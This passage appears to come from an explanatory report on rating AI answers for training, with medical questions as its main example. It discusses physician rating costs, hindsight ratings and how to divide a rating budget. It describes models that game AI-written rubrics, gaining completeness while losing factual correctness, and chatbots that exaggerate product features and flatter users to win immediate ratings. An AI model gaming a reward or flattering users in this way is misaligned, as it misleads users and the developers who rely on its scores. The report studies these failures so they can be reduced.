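The 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80, or about $2.16 per question. The cost was low partly because they worked fast. They spent an average of 5.4 minutes per question, which covered at least two reviews and possibly the three votes as well, so each task took only a minute or two. Some of these specialists may have checked no more carefully than a diligent casual rater.

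A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on AI-written medical rubrics and had three leading AI models judge the result. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

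A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. A rubric can list the warning signs that an answer about a cold should mention, but not every false statement the answer might add. Physician-written rubrics may be less lopsided, but in HealthBench, which uses them, 76% of the weight still rewarded inclusion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result in clinical consultations, where training raised scores for coverage but lowered scores on physicians' criteria. Penalizing errors more heavily, as some exams do with wrong guesses, is an obvious remedy, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it.

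The quality of the AI judge matters too. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak judge, it increasingly gave credit for things the answers hadn't done. By the end of training, all three leading models rejected 65% of the credits it had newly awarded on medical questions, up from 39% at the start. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

### Changing the rating task

Developers can also improve casual ratings by having someone other than the asker rate the answer, which should reduce sycophancy if the conjecture about askers as raters is right. Because the user knows things an outsider doesn't, a developer could still ask the user whether the answer was clear and addressed the question, and ask an outsider whether it was correct.

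Another option is to give casual raters a relevant source or a critique of each answer. Suppose they see a short extract from a guideline on colds beside the two answers about green mucus, and those who read and accept it vote as physicians do. In the invented example, the correction would win a majority once about 27% of casual raters read and accepted the extract, even with no experts in the pool. A physician could choose one extract for thousands of raters to use.

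Giving casual raters a source to consult helps only if the source is right and they read it. Crowdworkers in a study by Sharma and colleagues missed errors when they could not look anything up, so a source could improve their ratings. A critique written by the model being trained would be riskier than a guideline because it could repeat the answer's error or defend it persuasively.

A third option is to collect ratings after the rater has seen the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who could not see the products' features. A larger AI model played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes. In ordinary training, the shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. In the hindsight version, the shopper first decided what to buy and learned whether the product met their needs. Exaggerating a product's features would then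 no longer raise the rating, because the shopper would already know the truth.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
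|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer the better one. Training on hindsight ratings also helped slightly outside shopping. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

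These were small models learning from simulated shoppers, and whether a product has 8K resolution is a simple fact. Hindsight is less useful for judging advice about a cold, because colds usually clear up whatever the advice. Both simulated and real follow-up ratings could therefore reward advice to take needless antibiotics. Many users would also never return to give a rating.

### The case against simply using more experts

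Cost is the most obvious objection to hiring more experts to catch errors that others might miss. At the $130 an hour that general practitioners earned in the study of false medical statements, the physicians' work for *ClinAlign* would have cost about $82,000 instead of $15,000.

Every extra expert on one question also leaves less money for other questions. Lyu and colleagues varied the number of distinct medical questions from 1,000 to 20,000 while holding the total amount of training constant. Performance on HealthBench Hard rose as the number of questions increased, with the largest gains up to 5,000. They didn't vary the number of physicians per question, but the result suggests that adding a new question may help more than getting a second physician's opinion on an existing one. Specialists also cover only their own subjects, and many of the everyday problems people bring to chatbots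 have no specialists.

Experts have their own biases. They may share a profession's habits, favour long answers or reward caution so consistently that the language model hedges everything. If all the experts make the same mistake, hiring more of them will only reinforce it in the reward model.

Finally, users have a legitimate say. Coyne warns that leaving decisions to a company's designers risks elitism and paternalism, and a company-chosen panel of experts could raise the same objection on questions of value. Users can also supply evidence that experts lack, because sometimes only they can foresee how an answer would harm them. For example, a physician can judge whether a statement about obesity is accurate, but a patient may be better able to judge whether it is humiliating.

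### Illustration: dividing a rating budget

Suppose a developer has $12,000 to spend on questions about medical facts, tone and contested values. Five minutes of a physician's time costs $10, and a layperson's costs $1. The figures in this example are invented, except the 70% rate of agreement between physicians, which comes from Lyu and colleagues' data.

A developer who wanted an expert share of 30% on every kind of question could buy about 3,240 votes. If these were spread evenly, roughly $6,500 would pay for physicians' opinions on tone and contested values, where their medical knowledge gives them no special authority. The table shows an alternative.

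| Kind of question | Raters | Votes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical facts: 300 pairs of answers | Two physicians per pair, and a third if they disagree | 690 | $6,900 |
| Medical facts: 110 answers from the trained model | One physician per answer | 110 | $1,100 |
| Tone: 1,500 pairs of answers | One user per pair | 1,500 | $1,500 |
| Contested values: 25 questions | A random sample of 100 people per question | 2,500 | $2,500 |

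Two physicians agree 70% of the time and the other 30% of pairs need a third vote, so each medical pair needs 2.3 votes on average. The second row covers a check after training, in case the model has learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Both answers in each tone pair make the same factual claims, so users can't favor one because its claims match their views. With 100 people per contested question, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, small enough to tell a clear majority from an even split.

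The developer would then train separate reward models for accuracy and tone, and maximize the tone score while keeping the accuracy score above a set minimum. The developer would use the votes on contested values to decide how the model handles those 25 questions and others like them.

The best division depends heavily on prices. At the $24 an hour that Lyu and colleagues paid, a five-minute vote from a physician would cost $2, and the $6,900 in the first row would cover 1,500 medical pairs instead of 300.
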